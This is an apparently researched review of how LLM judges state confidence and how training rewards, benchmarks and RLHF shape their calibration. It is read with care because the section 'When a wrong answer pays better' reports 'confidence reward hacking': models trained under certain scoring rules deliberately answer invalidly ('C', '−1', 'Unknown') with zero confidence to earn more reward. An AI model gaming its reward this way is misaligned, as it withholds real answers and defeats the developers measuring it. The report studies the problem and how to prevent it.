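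The trained judge would still say "A" every time, but its stated confidence would reflect how readers were divided. If the label could also be "tie", the confidence would reflect only part of that division. With the full 5–3–2 split, "A" at 50% doesn't show how the other half divides between "B" and "tie". *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains a model on a distribution over answers instead of a single answer with a confidence.

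Damani and colleagues removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the HotpotQA training questions and both from another third, so that the model would have reason to be uncertain. RLCR reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, with an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for the right-or-wrong reward. On mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy. Across six datasets unlike HotpotQA, it fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still a large error. On these datasets, the model's confidences in contradictory answers to the same question sometimes added up to more than 100%. A judge would make the same mistake if it gave 80% confidence to A with the responses in one order and 80% to B with the order reversed.

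A developer can get some of this benefit without changing the reward. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether answers from a model trained with the right-or-wrong reward were correct, and its error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets. This approach requires training and running two models, as well as examples in which the answer is sometimes right and sometimes wrong under similar conditions. Preference data supplies such examples whenever people disagree.

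Another experiment gave the model half a point for declining to answer. This left the error at 0.31, because the reward trains a model only to tell whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%. A judge choosing between two responses would learn even less, because the likelier of two labels always has at least a 50% chance of being right. A judge that estimated the split accurately would therefore never gain by declining.

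### When a wrong answer pays better

The Brier score isn't the only proper scoring rule, but some of the others backfire when a developer adds them to a correctness reward. Under the logarithmic rule, a right answer earns $1 + \ln q$ and a wrong one earns $\ln(1-q)$. For a fixed answer, honesty is still the best report. An honest judge that says "A" on the condolence replies then averages

$$0.625 + 0.625\ln 0.625 + 0.375\ln 0.375 \approx -0.04$$

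A judge that writes an invalid verdict such as "C" and states 0% confidence is certain to be wrong, so its stated confidence is perfectly accurate. It earns 0, which is a better score than a judge gets by trying to give a correct verdict.

Damani and colleagues give the general condition. Let $S(p,1)$ be the penalty for stating confidence $p$ in an answer that proves right, and $S(p,0)$ the penalty if it proves wrong. The reward for being correct must be at least $S(p,1) - S(p,0)$ at every $p$. Otherwise an answer that is slightly more likely to be right can lower the expected reward, because being right with low confidence carries a heavy penalty. For the Brier score the difference is $1-2p$, which never exceeds 1, so a reward of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic rule it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no finite reward is enough.

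They confirmed this with a toy task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong. With the Brier score, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had a calibration error of 0.02. With the logarithmic rule, it answered −1 with zero confidence almost every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its calibration was perfect. The logarithmic rule did not cause this collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%.

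Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found the same failure on ordinary datasets. They call it confidence reward hacking. Their 3-billion-parameter model sometimes hacked the reward by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The table shows accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing.

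| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With the Brier score (as in RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With the logarithmic rule | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier score breaks the condition, even though the score is still bounded. The model then gave up mostly on harder questions, and its accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy ones and by more than half on hard ones. On DeepMath, a set of difficult math problems, accuracy fell almost to zero with either of the last two rewards.

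For a judge, the hard cases include pairs of responses that people disagree about. Tan and colleagues calculate that a model gets more reward by failing deliberately when its chance of being right is below 50% with the doubled Brier score, or below about 65% with the logarithmic rule. The first threshold shouldn't affect a judge choosing between two responses, because one verdict always has at least a 50% chance of being right. But under the logarithmic rule, the judge could get more reward by refusing to answer whenever people split more evenly than about 65 to 35.

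Tan and colleagues also show how to build rewards that can't be gamed in this way, starting from a quiz scoring rule by Adam Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$ points and a blank earns 0, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above the threshold $t$. Stating a confidence of 62.5% is like answering every quiz with a threshold below 62.5% and leaving the rest blank. Adding up the scores over all thresholds, with any positive weights, gives a reward that favors both an honest confidence and the answer most likely to be right. Weights of $2(1-t)$ give RLCR's reward.

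By this standard, the plain right-or-wrong reward is only weakly safe. It never rewards a wrong answer, but reporting an honest confidence earns no more than reporting any other number. In the experiments, this reward generally produced the most overconfident models.

### A second source of overconfidence

GRPO can make a judge overconfident even when the developer uses a sound scoring rule. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast events with random outcomes and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they had given to what happened. The models gave no separate answer to get wrong, so they couldn't game this reward, and their expected reward was highest when they reported their actual estimates.

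Their first test used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own fixed chance of a "yes". Standard GRPO drove the forecasts to the limits of the scale, 1% for categories with a chance below one half and 99% for those above it. In the second test, a 4-billion-parameter language model predicted whether turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity in human cells. Removing the division by the standard deviation fixed the problem in both:

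| Training method | ECE, artificial data | ECE, gene data | Accuracy, artificial data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

Accuracy counts only whether a forecast falls on the right side of 50%, so it gave almost no sign of the problem.

The condolence replies show how the division does this. Suppose a judge forecasts the chance that a randomly chosen reader, among the eight who took a side, picked A. It writes two forecasts, 60% and 65%, which lie equally far from the true 62.5%. GRPO scores both against the same reader's choice, here with the Brier score as a penalty:

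| The reader's choice | Reward for 60% | Reward for 65% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (62.5% of the time) | −0.1600 | −0.1225 | 0.0375 in favor of 65% |
| B (37.5% of the time) | −0.3600 | −0.4225 | 0.0625 in favor of 60% |

The 65% forecast scores better more often, but by a smaller margin. The differences cancel exactly when weighted by how often each case occurs, so training does not move the forecast up or down on average. This balance makes the scoring rule proper.

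Dividing by the standard deviation destroys it. In a group of two, the better forecast always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however much their rewards differ. The 65% forecast now gets +1 in 62.5% of cases and −1 in 37.5%, an average of +0.25, so the forecast moves up. As with the right-or-wrong reward, the direction it moves depends only on which outcome is more common.

Larger groups behave in much the same way. The division shrinks each outcome's effect on the update in proportion to how widely the rewards vary when that outcome occurs. When the forecasts cluster above 50%, rewards vary more if the reader chose B, so those cases count for too little. In this example, the update pushes the forecasts towards about 74% instead of 62.5%. Once they reach 74%, the imbalance is greater and the target rises to about 82%, and the process continues towards certainty. Bereket and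 Leskovec describe the same feedback loop for the logarithmic reward. They found a similar bias in GRPO's estimates for a Brier reward, though they didn't train a model with one.

The same correction has since helped with forecasting real events. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for news and forecast the answers to prediction-market questions. They also extended the analysis to more than two outcomes, which would include a judge's choice between A, B and a tie. With more than two outcomes, the division can sharpen the forecast, flatten it or shift probability from one outcome to another. In their tests, the division worsened the probability scores but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct.

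None of these experiments used preference data, although Bereket and Leskovec name preference modeling as a task with random outcomes. The argument should still apply wherever the label depends on which annotator the developer happened to ask, but only to a judge rewarded for the probability it states. Dropping the division won't help a judge with a plain right-or-wrong reward, because the division doesn't cause the slope of $0.25q$. Damani and colleagues trained RLCR without the division, and Tan and colleagues also left it out of their experiments, so their results don't show how these rewards perform under standard GRPO.

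### Can one reward teach both?

According to RLCR's theorem, the best possible model is both accurate and calibrated, but training may not produce that model. Ma and colleagues prove that the two goals conflict during training if the model is overconfident and its more confident outputs tend to be the correct ones. Improving calibration then means making those confident outputs less likely, while improving accuracy means making them more likely.

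The proof treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target for its confidence. But an overconfident model can also close the gap by getting more answers right, and including this would add a term that reduces the conflict between the two goals. The conflict is therefore less inevitable than the proposition suggests, and how much RLCR lowers accuracy has to be measured.

The loss of accuracy varies widely. Damani and colleagues found a loss of less than one percentage point on the tasks they trained on. Lee and Lee found a loss of 2.0 points in mathematics with a similar model, but 7.4 points with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In Ma and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 40.0% with right-or-wrong training and 32.8% with RLCR, a difference of about two problems out of 30. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, accuracy was 32.0% with right-or-wrong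 training and 26.7% with RLCR.

Ma and colleagues' own method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), separates the reward for correctness from the reward for calibration. The reasoning and answer receive the usual 1 or 0, and the calibration reward applies only to the words that state the confidence. The confidence target blends whether this answer was right with the share of the group's answers that were right. Across five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO had 60.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.13, compared with 56.5% and 0.14 for RLCR.

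Liu and Wang (2026) also separate the two goals in *Think Through Uncertainty*, which covers long factual answers where each claim has its own confidence. They report that the model drifted towards high confidence in every claim when trained with a single combined reward, so they train confidence first and correctness afterwards.

DCPO's confidence reward would work badly on preferences. In mathematics, if five of a model's eight attempts are right, 62.5% is a sensible confidence. But a judge that has learned to say "A" every time will find that all its attempts match the label or none do, depending on which reader supplied it. DCPO penalizes the absolute difference between the confidence $c$ and this target, so the expected reward on the condolence replies is

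$$-0.625\,(1-c) - 0.375\,c = -0.625 + 0.25\,c$$

This has the same slope as the right-or-wrong reward, and the best confidence to report is again 100%. Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's reward isn't a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't guarantee that a model gets the highest expected reward by reporting its actual confidence. A developer could keep the separate rewards and use the Brier score for the confidence reward.

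### Do reasoning models know when they are unsure?

Developers often use right-or-wrong rewards to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that these models usually state their confidence more accurately than ordinary chat models, although one might expect the reverse if such rewards encourage overconfidence. They compared six reasoning models with chat models from the same families on six sets of questions with known answers. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better on every measure of calibration.

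The researchers traced the advantage to the reasoning itself. R1-Distill-Qwen had a calibration error of 0.04 on trivia questions, which rose to 0.16 when they edited its reasoning to remove the alternatives it had considered and the steps it had retraced. Qwen3's error was 0.06 with extended reasoning and 0.21 without it. Ordinary chat models also became better calibrated when the prompt included examples of this kind of reasoning.

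This doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues, who tested something different. They trained the same starting model with different rewards, so their results show the reward's effect. Yoon and colleagues compared finished models that differed in much of their training, and their Qwen3 test changed only whether the model reasoned before answering. Their results show that extended reasoning can improve stated confidence, but they don't show whether the right-or-wrong reward helped or harmed it. R1-Distill-Qwen, for instance, learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, without reinforcement learning of its own.

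One of Damani and colleagues' tests separates the effect of the reward from the effect of reasoning about uncertainty, and the reward made far more difference. Prompting the right-or-wrong model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it.

Even the reasoning models rarely stated a confidence below 55%. A model may need much lower numbers on a trivia question with many possible answers. A judge that picks the likelier of two labels never needs to go below 50%, but it does need the range just above 50%, where contested pairs lie. Extended reasoning may also help less with those pairs than with trivia, where a model that considers alternatives can discover that its first answer was doubtful. With the condolence replies, a judge can reason without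 any mistake and still not know how many readers prefer practical help to sympathy.

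## How overconfident LLM judges are

Most of the models in the previous section answered questions rather than judging other models' responses. Researchers have also tested how well judges' confidence matches their accuracy, and the results range from fairly good to very bad. Some of this variation comes from real differences between models, and the rest comes from how researchers measure a judge's confidence and decide which verdicts are correct.

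### Reading a judge's confidence

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) measured each judge's confidence in three ways. They asked the judge to state its confidence as a number. They also ran it ten times with some randomness and counted the verdicts, so seven votes for A meant 70% confidence in A. Finally, they read the probabilities that the model assigned to "A" and "B" when it wrote the verdict, rescaled them to add up to 100%, and took the larger as its confidence.

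*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these signals aren't interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on another. Repeated runs reveal only the doubt that makes a judge's answer vary between random samples. A judge that favors whichever response comes first may do so in all ten runs, and its unanimous vote will then reflect the order of the responses. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time across repeated trials but with one another only 76% of the time. Token probabilities can hide doubt when a judge reasons before answering, because once its written reasoning has concluded that A is better, the letter "A" is almost certain to follow, however close the decision was.

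The answer format also affects the verdict. Jha had one judge answer in a structured format and with a single bare token, changing only the format. The two verdicts matched on only 47.2% of 500 items. Changing the format moved 146 verdicts from A to B and only 3 from B to A. A probability read from the bare token would therefore have been a poor guide to the judge's structured verdicts.

Developers can't always get token probabilities. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), Anthropic has never provided them for Claude, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI provides them for GPT-5.4 only in some configurations. The usual advice was to prefer token probabilities to the model's stated confidence, which tends to be a high, round number, but *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) had already found that the better signal depended on the model.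 Claude 2's stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated from its repeated answers, while Claude 1 was worse at stating its confidence than OpenAI's models.

### Fourteen judges on JudgeBench

Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of responses to difficult questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect response. The table shows each judge's accuracy when it also stated its confidence, and its expected calibration error (in percentage points) under each method.

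| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated number | ECE, ten runs | ECE, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8 | 13.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0 | 18.5 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 65.7% | 27.3 | 18.1 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 59.7% | 31.0 | 15.1 | – |
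| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.7% | 32.7 | 42.3 | 42.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 49.7% | 36.2 | 47.9 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 47.4 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.4% | 30.5 | 14.4 | – |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.9% | 57.0 | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 |

For all four GPT models, the stated number was the best of the three signals, so asking for it revealed some doubt that the verdicts alone didn't show. For the two R1-Distill models, ten runs gave a much better estimate.

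The judges' average stated confidence probably varied much less than their calibration error. A judge's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its calibration error, and it equals that sum if the judge is overconfident at every confidence level. The sum is between 82% and 95% for 13 of the 14 models. So most judges seem to have been nearly 90% confident on average, with the large differences in calibration error coming mainly from differences in accuracy.

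This helps to interpret the gap between DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the same developer. R1's error of 12.1 points, against 36.2 for V3, counts against any simple claim that reasoning training makes judges more overconfident. But the sums are 89% for R1 and 86% for V3, so R1 was probably no more modest. It was right far more often. The prompt also asked for the verdict and the number before the explanation, so V3 had to commit itself at once, while R1 could reason first. (Another table in the paper swaps some results between R1 and Qwen3, and between V3 and GPT-4o. The figures within each pair are so close that the comparison holds either way.)

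### Scores below chance

Four of the judges were right less than 45% of the time, while guessing between two responses should give about 50%. The scoring rule in *JudgeBench* (2024) probably explains these low scores. Under that rule, the judge sees each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as wrong. Mistral-Nemo's 80% error rate probably doesn't mean it picked the wrong response in 80% of single comparisons. If it had, reversing its verdicts would make them right 80% of the time. A smaller Mistral model tested in *JudgeBench* chose the first response in 624 of 700 comparisons and scored 7.4%.

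Tian and colleagues don't say how they handled the order of the responses. They may have used JudgeBench's two-order rule, since their prompt reuses much of the wording of JudgeBench's basic prompt and their 49.7% for GPT-4o is close to the 50.9% that *JudgeBench* reports under that rule. If they did, the rule inflated the calibration errors. As with J1's consistency reward, independent guesses are right in both orders only a quarter of the time, so a judge that guesses and correctly reports 50% confidence each time will look 25 points overconfident.

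If GPT-4o was right in both orders on 49.7% of pairs, its accuracy in single comparisons was between 49.7% and 74.9%, depending on how many of the other pairs it got right in one order. Its average confidence was about 89%, so it was overconfident by 14 to 39 points. The same calculation gives 34 to 74 points for Mistral-Nemo. Both judges were overconfident, but perhaps by much less than the table suggests.

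The choice of pairs also puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage. JudgeBench sampled several answers from GPT-4o to each question and kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy as a judge was 64.3% on this set, but 44.8% on a second set built the same way from its own answers. A model's calibration on questions chosen because it answered them inconsistently is weak evidence of its calibration on ordinary questions.

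The study's main limitation is that every pair in JudgeBench has a right answer. It measures whether judges are less confident when they misjudge a proof or a program, but it can't show whether their confidence reflects disagreement among readers, such as when three in ten prefer the practical condolence reply.

### Newer models

Hsiao tested how well ten models, including several from 2026, judge whether a text is faithful to its source. Each judge read one text at a time, answered true or false, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. In a second version, Hsiao used the prompt to warn the judge that it had been overconfident in the past and to ask it to argue both sides before deciding. Accuracy here gives equal weight to true and false cases.

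| Judge | Accuracy, basic prompt | ECE, basic prompt | ECE, warning and debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 8.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 13.1 | 11.2 |

GPT-4o's error is 39 points on JudgeBench but only 8 here, where it does better than the newer models. A model's overconfidence can therefore vary between benchmarks, so one benchmark isn't enough to measure it. Most of the reduction in calibration error came from the warning, and the debate by itself hardly changed it. With both, the older models lost 1.8 points of accuracy and the newer ones gained 0.7.

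On more subjective tasks, such as rating a summary's relevance, Hsiao measured how well the scores followed experts' ratings, not how well calibrated they were. As the experts agreed less, stated confidence held up better than token probabilities for the GPT-5 models. For earlier GPT models, token probabilities held up better.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some questions needed spatial reasoning or careful arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something the model couldn't know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and calibration errors of 7 and 9 points. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, with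 an error of 5 points. Guessing at random and reporting 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent but small model, with a Brier score of 0.367.

More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question, so the best models are not necessarily overconfident. However, the models answered quiz questions and did not judge other models' responses.

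### When the majority is the wrong target

If there is no correct choice between two responses, researchers have to decide what to compare the judge's confidence with, and they usually use the majority's answer. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that this comparison is theoretically unsound when people inherently disagree.

Suppose 100 pairs of responses each divide people 62.5% to 37.5%, as the condolence replies divided the eight people who took a side. One judge always picks the more popular response and reports 62.5% confidence, matching the share of people who prefer it. Its picks all match the majority labels, so its measured accuracy is 100% and its calibration error is 37.5 points. A second judge makes the same picks with 100% confidence and has a calibration error of zero. This measure therefore rates the second judge as perfectly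 calibrated and the first as badly underconfident, even though only the first judge's confidence reflects how much people disagree.

The second judge's 100% is legitimate as verdict confidence, but it looks the same whether a third of the public objects or nobody does.

Comparing a judge's confidence with the choice of one randomly drawn person only partly solves the problem, because the judge can be calibrated on average even if it reports the same confidence for contested and uncontested pairs. Baan and colleagues therefore compare the model with people on each item. They check whether the probability it gives each answer matches the share of people who chose it, whether it ranks the answers in the same order as people do, and whether its predictions are as spread out as people's answers.

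They measure spread by entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1.58 bits when three possible answers are equally common. If a judge predicts 70–20–10 for the condolence replies, where the ten readers split 50–30–20, it ranks the replies correctly, but its frequencies are off by up to 20 points. It also predicts too little disagreement, with an entropy of 1.16 bits instead of 1.49. Entropy alone isn't enough either, because a prediction of 30–50–20 has the correct entropy but the wrong winner.

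### Judges compared with groups of people

Few studies make this kind of comparison, and most that do use tasks other than choosing between responses. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 Reddit comments, each labeled by three to five people with emotions such as amusement or annoyance. Four models labeled every comment 40 times. The correlation between the entropy of the models' answers and the entropy of the people's was 0.20 to 0.24, so the models varied their answers only slightly more on comments that divided people. A much smaller model, trained on labels from the same dataset, reached 0.47.

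With so few annotators per comment, the human entropies are rough estimates, which lowers every correlation. But the smaller model did twice as well with the same noise. The researchers also point out that random variation in a model's answers is different from disagreement between people who read a comment differently.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, used better human data. In the ChaosNLI dataset, 100 people judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Lail asked GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model, to predict how the 100 answers were split. On average, the model put nearly a quarter of the probability on the wrong answers, about three times the difference between two random halves of the annotators. Its average stated confidence was above 90%.

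The same model also forecast the results of 100 rolls of a three-sided die from a description of the die. When it had no information about the die's bias, it stated 91% confidence in its forecast. When it learned only that the die was weighted, its confidence fell to 0.4%, though its forecasts were about as inaccurate as before. Its confidence seems to have depended more on the wording of the description than on the likely size of the error.

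Models sometimes err towards uncertainty. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, gave ten models 220 US Supreme Court opinions and asked 14 questions about each, such as whether it followed the text of the law or its purpose. Three law-trained annotators had answered the same questions, and both models and annotators could answer "hard to say". For seven of the ten models, the most common mismatch was a "hard to say" from the model where an annotator had given a definite answer. All ten models chose "hard to say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three differed.

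So these models do respond to human disagreement when the format lets them express it. The result doesn't show that they are underconfident in general, because this measure can count a model as overconfident only where an annotator said "hard to say", which may have been rare. But it suggests that some of the judges' certainty comes from a format that allows only "A" or "B".

An LLM judge's verdicts on matters of taste also contain some information about what share of people prefer each option. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) used a judge to compare how persuasive arguments were, which two people agreed on only 56% of the time. It reports that the judge matched the majority in 72% of cases, and that its choices had a correlation of 0.49 with the share of people who preferred each argument. A judge's stated confidence may add little information. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same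 Stories?* (2026), a judge decided which of two stories was more like a third, and gave its top confidence score in most cases. In those cases, it agreed with people 97% of the time when they were also very confident, but much less often in the few cases where they were unsure.

### Recalibrating a judge

If a judge is consistently overconfident, a developer can leave the model alone and correct its numbers. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each stated probability by a constant $T$, which the developer fits on examples with known labels:

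$$g(s) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

With $T = 2$, a stated confidence of 90% becomes 75%. The correction keeps the confidences in the same order, so if a judge is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, no value of $T$ will help distinguish its wrong verdicts from its right ones.

The correction may also fail on a new kind of task. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested 13 judges on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summarization and code. They fitted corrections on one kind and applied them to another, 1,176 times in all. A common correction with two adjustable constants did harm in 34% of transfers. Fitting temperature scaling on just 16 labeled examples of the new task reduced this to 9%. Most of the judges were small, and each test used only 24 examples, so the individual results are noisy. Overall, the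 results still favor fitting a correction on a few labels from the new task rather than many from an old one.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from it. Suppose a judge gives the same scores on two new tasks but is always right on one and right half the time on the other. A correction based only on the scores must give the same numbers for both. If it reports 75%, it is 25 points off on both, and any other number is further off on one of them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that its method for correcting a judge's overall results assumes the judge makes the same errors on new data as on the labeled sample. Differences in length or style can break that assumption.

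With preferences, the task can change while the text stays the same, because readers in another country may split differently over the same two condolence replies while a judge may still give the same score. Correcting a judge against majority labels would turn an accurate 62.5% into 100%, for the reason that Baan and colleagues give. Inoshita and colleagues instead fitted their corrections to the full spread of people's answers. The best correction brought three of the four models 12–14% closer to people, but all four remained well behind the model trained on the dataset.

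### Combining several judges

Different judges make different mistakes, so a panel can be more accurate and better calibrated than its members. On JudgeBench, a majority vote of Tian and colleagues' judges was right on 80.0% of pairs, with a calibration error of 10.8 points. Both figures are better than those of any single judge that stated its confidence.

They then gave all the verdicts, confidences and explanations to another model, which they call a fuser, to make the final decision. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy rose to 86.3% and the error fell to 6.4 points. It overruled the majority 46 times and was right 34 times. GPT-4o overruled the majority 118 times and was right only 6 times, which left its accuracy at 49.7%, the same as when it judged alone, and its calibration slightly worse. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 76.9% alone to 68.6% as a fuser, and its error rose from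 12.1 to 21.4 points. The gain therefore depends heavily on which model is the fuser, and a developer needs labeled examples to find out which one to trust.

A panel's agreement on a matter of taste also doesn't measure how many people share that taste. If all 14 judges choose the warmer condolence reply, this shows that the models have similar priorities, but some people would still rather have practical advice.

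### When to ask a person

Developers can also let the judge decide the easy cases and pass the rest to people. The simplest rule is to accept any verdict above a certain confidence. Tian and colleagues looked at verdicts in the extreme tenths of the confidence scale, which for a choice between two responses should mostly mean 90% or more. GPT-4.1 placed 38% of its verdicts there, and 83% of those were right. Mistral-Nemo placed 89% there, but only 20% of those were right, so under this rule developers would have accepted most of its errors.

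A judge's confidence can also be low for two reasons. It may be unable to predict how people would divide, in which case asking some of them helps. Or it may correctly predict that they are divided, in which case more labels won't make them agree. Lail's method separates the two cases by treating the judge's prediction as a small number of extra votes. On ChaosNLI, each prediction was worth about five votes.

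Suppose a judge predicts 80–10–10 for the condolence replies, and its prediction counts as five votes: 4 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.5 for a tie. Adding the ten readers' answers brings the totals to 9, 3.5 and 2.5, so the new estimate is 60–23–17. If 100 readers had split in the same proportions as the ten, the estimate would be 51–29–20, and further labels would barely change it. The developer would then know almost exactly how readers split, but the readers would disagree as much as before.

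Lail compared rules for choosing which tenth of the ChaosNLI items to send for more labels. Choosing the items with the highest total uncertainty removed 8.2 units of error. Choosing those with the most uncertainty due to the judge's lack of knowledge removed 15.0, or 83% more for the same number of labels. Choosing the items with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, which is too close to 15.0 to distinguish with this data. The judge was about equally reliable on all the items, so the number of existing labels was almost the only useful information for choosing among them.

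Lail notes that most systems for passing cases to people are designed to reach a single correct verdict. That works for a disputed proof, which an expert can check. But sending the condolence replies to one bereavement counselor would only replace the judge's verdict with another single opinion.

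## When the judge's verdict trains another model

Developers often use a judge's verdict, or a score based on it, as the reward for a policy that writes replies to users. The policy learns from the judge instead of the ten readers. Even if the judge predicted exactly how the readers divide, the policy could still learn to write only one kind of reply, because the result also depends on how strongly the training favors the higher score.

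### Where the training leads

The usual training objective rewards high scores and subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it was before this stage. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes reply $y$, and $r(y)$ is the reward, the policy maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policy matches the reference and grows as the two move apart. The smaller $\beta$ is, the less the policy loses by moving away. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. Setting the derivative for each $\pi(y)$ to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1, gives $\ln\pi(y) = \ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant,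 so

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With two replies, training multiplies the starting odds of A over B by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$.

Suppose the policy starts out equally likely to write either condolence reply, and the developer drops the two ties. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the remaining eight choices gives A a reward 0.51 higher than the other reply's. If the majority's choice instead gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0, the difference is 1. The table also includes a pair that readers split 51 to 49.

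| Reward | Readers' split | A's share at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 62.5–37.5 | 62.5% | 99.4% | over 99.999% |
| Bradley–Terry | 51–49 | 51.0% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 1 or 0 | either | 73.1% | 99.995% | over 99.999% |

The 1-or-0 reward leads to the same policy whatever the size of the majority. The Bradley–Terry reward varies with the majority's size, and at $\beta = 1$ the resulting policy reproduces the readers' split exactly. But at $\beta = 0.01$, where optimisation is stronger, even a 49% minority gets its preferred reply less than 2% of the time. A soft reward like this therefore protects the minority only if the optimisation is weak.

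Developers usually choose the stronger settings. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical values of $\beta$ as 0.01 to 0.1. It shows that the penalised optimum raises each reply's preference share to the power $1/\beta$, which is 10 to 100 for these values. With $\beta = 0.1$, an 80% majority becomes 99.9999%. These figures describe the end of training, so a developer who stops early gets a less extreme policy.

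### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, introduced the term "preference collapse" for cases where a trained policy virtually ignores a minority's preference. Their main concern is the reference policy. Even at $\beta = 1$, the trained policy matches the readers' split only if the reference policy is evenly balanced. If the reference policy writes A nine times in ten, the odds of A become $9 \times 5/3 = 15$ to 1, and its share rises to 93.8%. If the reference policy writes B nine times in ten, A's share is only 15.6% after training, although most readers prefer it. A reply that the reference policy never writes can't appear after training, regardless of how many readers prefer it.

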